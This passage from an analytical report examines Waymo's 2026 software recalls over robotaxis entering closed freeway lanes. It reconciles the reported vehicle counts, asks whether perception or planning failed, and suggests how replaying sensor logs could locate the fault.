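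Press reports also give different numbers of vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives 4,488 for each of the November recalls, which is consistent with Wilkins's "over 4,400". The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* notes a report of 3,871. That is the figure in NHTSA's documents for the June recall, so the report probably repeated the older number.

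| | June recall | November closed-lane recall |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 3,871 | 4,488 |
| Driving system | Fifth generation | Fifth and sixth generation |
| Dated entries | 6 in Phoenix, 7 in the Bay Area | 8 up to 6 November, 3 on 9 November |
| Remedy | New software from 16 June | Pending; cars stay off freeways |

Neither total measures how often the cars fail. The June report estimates that 100 per cent of the vehicles have the defect, because they all ran the affected software, but it lists only 13 entries by date. The recall accounts also don't give the number of closures the cars passed correctly.

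### Perception or planning

The cones, signs and barriers at a freeway closure are almost certainly common in Waymo's training data, but the way they are arranged there is less common. A row of cones may close one lane, guide traffic into another, or be stored on the shoulder until a crew needs it. A detector could find every cone and the car could still misidentify which lane they close. Testing the detector on separate images of cones would then produce an excellent score without revealing the problem.

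The public record does not establish which part of the system failed, and the field for the cause of the defect is blank. Perception works out what is around the car, and planning decides where to drive. Waymo told NHTSA that in the April events the cars did not recognise the ramp closure signs, which points to perception. For May, the stated reason is that the system gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, which would be a planning error, "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone, which would be a perception error.

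The wording for the autumn is no clearer. Wilkins quotes the phrase "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which again covers both recognition and avoidance. He credits the phrase to the DMV but links it to NHTSA's recall report.

Two other Waymo recalls are easier to classify. In the flood case, the car detected the water and responded badly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped or were stopping for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Those cars had evidently detected the bus, so a detection failure can't fully explain what they did.

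Even a confirmed perception error might not be an error by a vision model. Waymo's cars use cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The fault could lie in one sensor, in how the software combines the sensor data, or in a map that didn't show the closure. NHTSA's report on the June recall doesn't name a sensor.

The closed-lane entries meet most of the candidate test when treated as failures of the whole vehicle. Waymo offered rides on freeways, where closures are a normal part of operation. Road crews placed the cones for drivers to understand, the lanes really were closed, and the events occurred often enough to lead to two recalls. The entries also fit the human-reference view, since a competent driver should usually be able to recognise such a closure.

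The literal harm condition is the exception, since Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events in the autumn. The DMV acted anyway because a car moving at speed among road workers could kill someone, which supports wording the condition in terms of possible harm. The ODD condition also gives an odd result now that Waymo has taken its cars off freeways. If one entered a freeway by mistake and drove through the cones, the literal test would not count the error because it happened outside the new limits.

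Engineers with access to the cars' recordings could replay the sensor data from each entry and check whether the software had detected the cones, whether it had marked the lane as closed, and which route it had ranked highest. If it missed the cones, they could repeat the run with each sensor's data removed in turn to see which one mattered. They would need these results to know whether more images of construction zones were likely to help.
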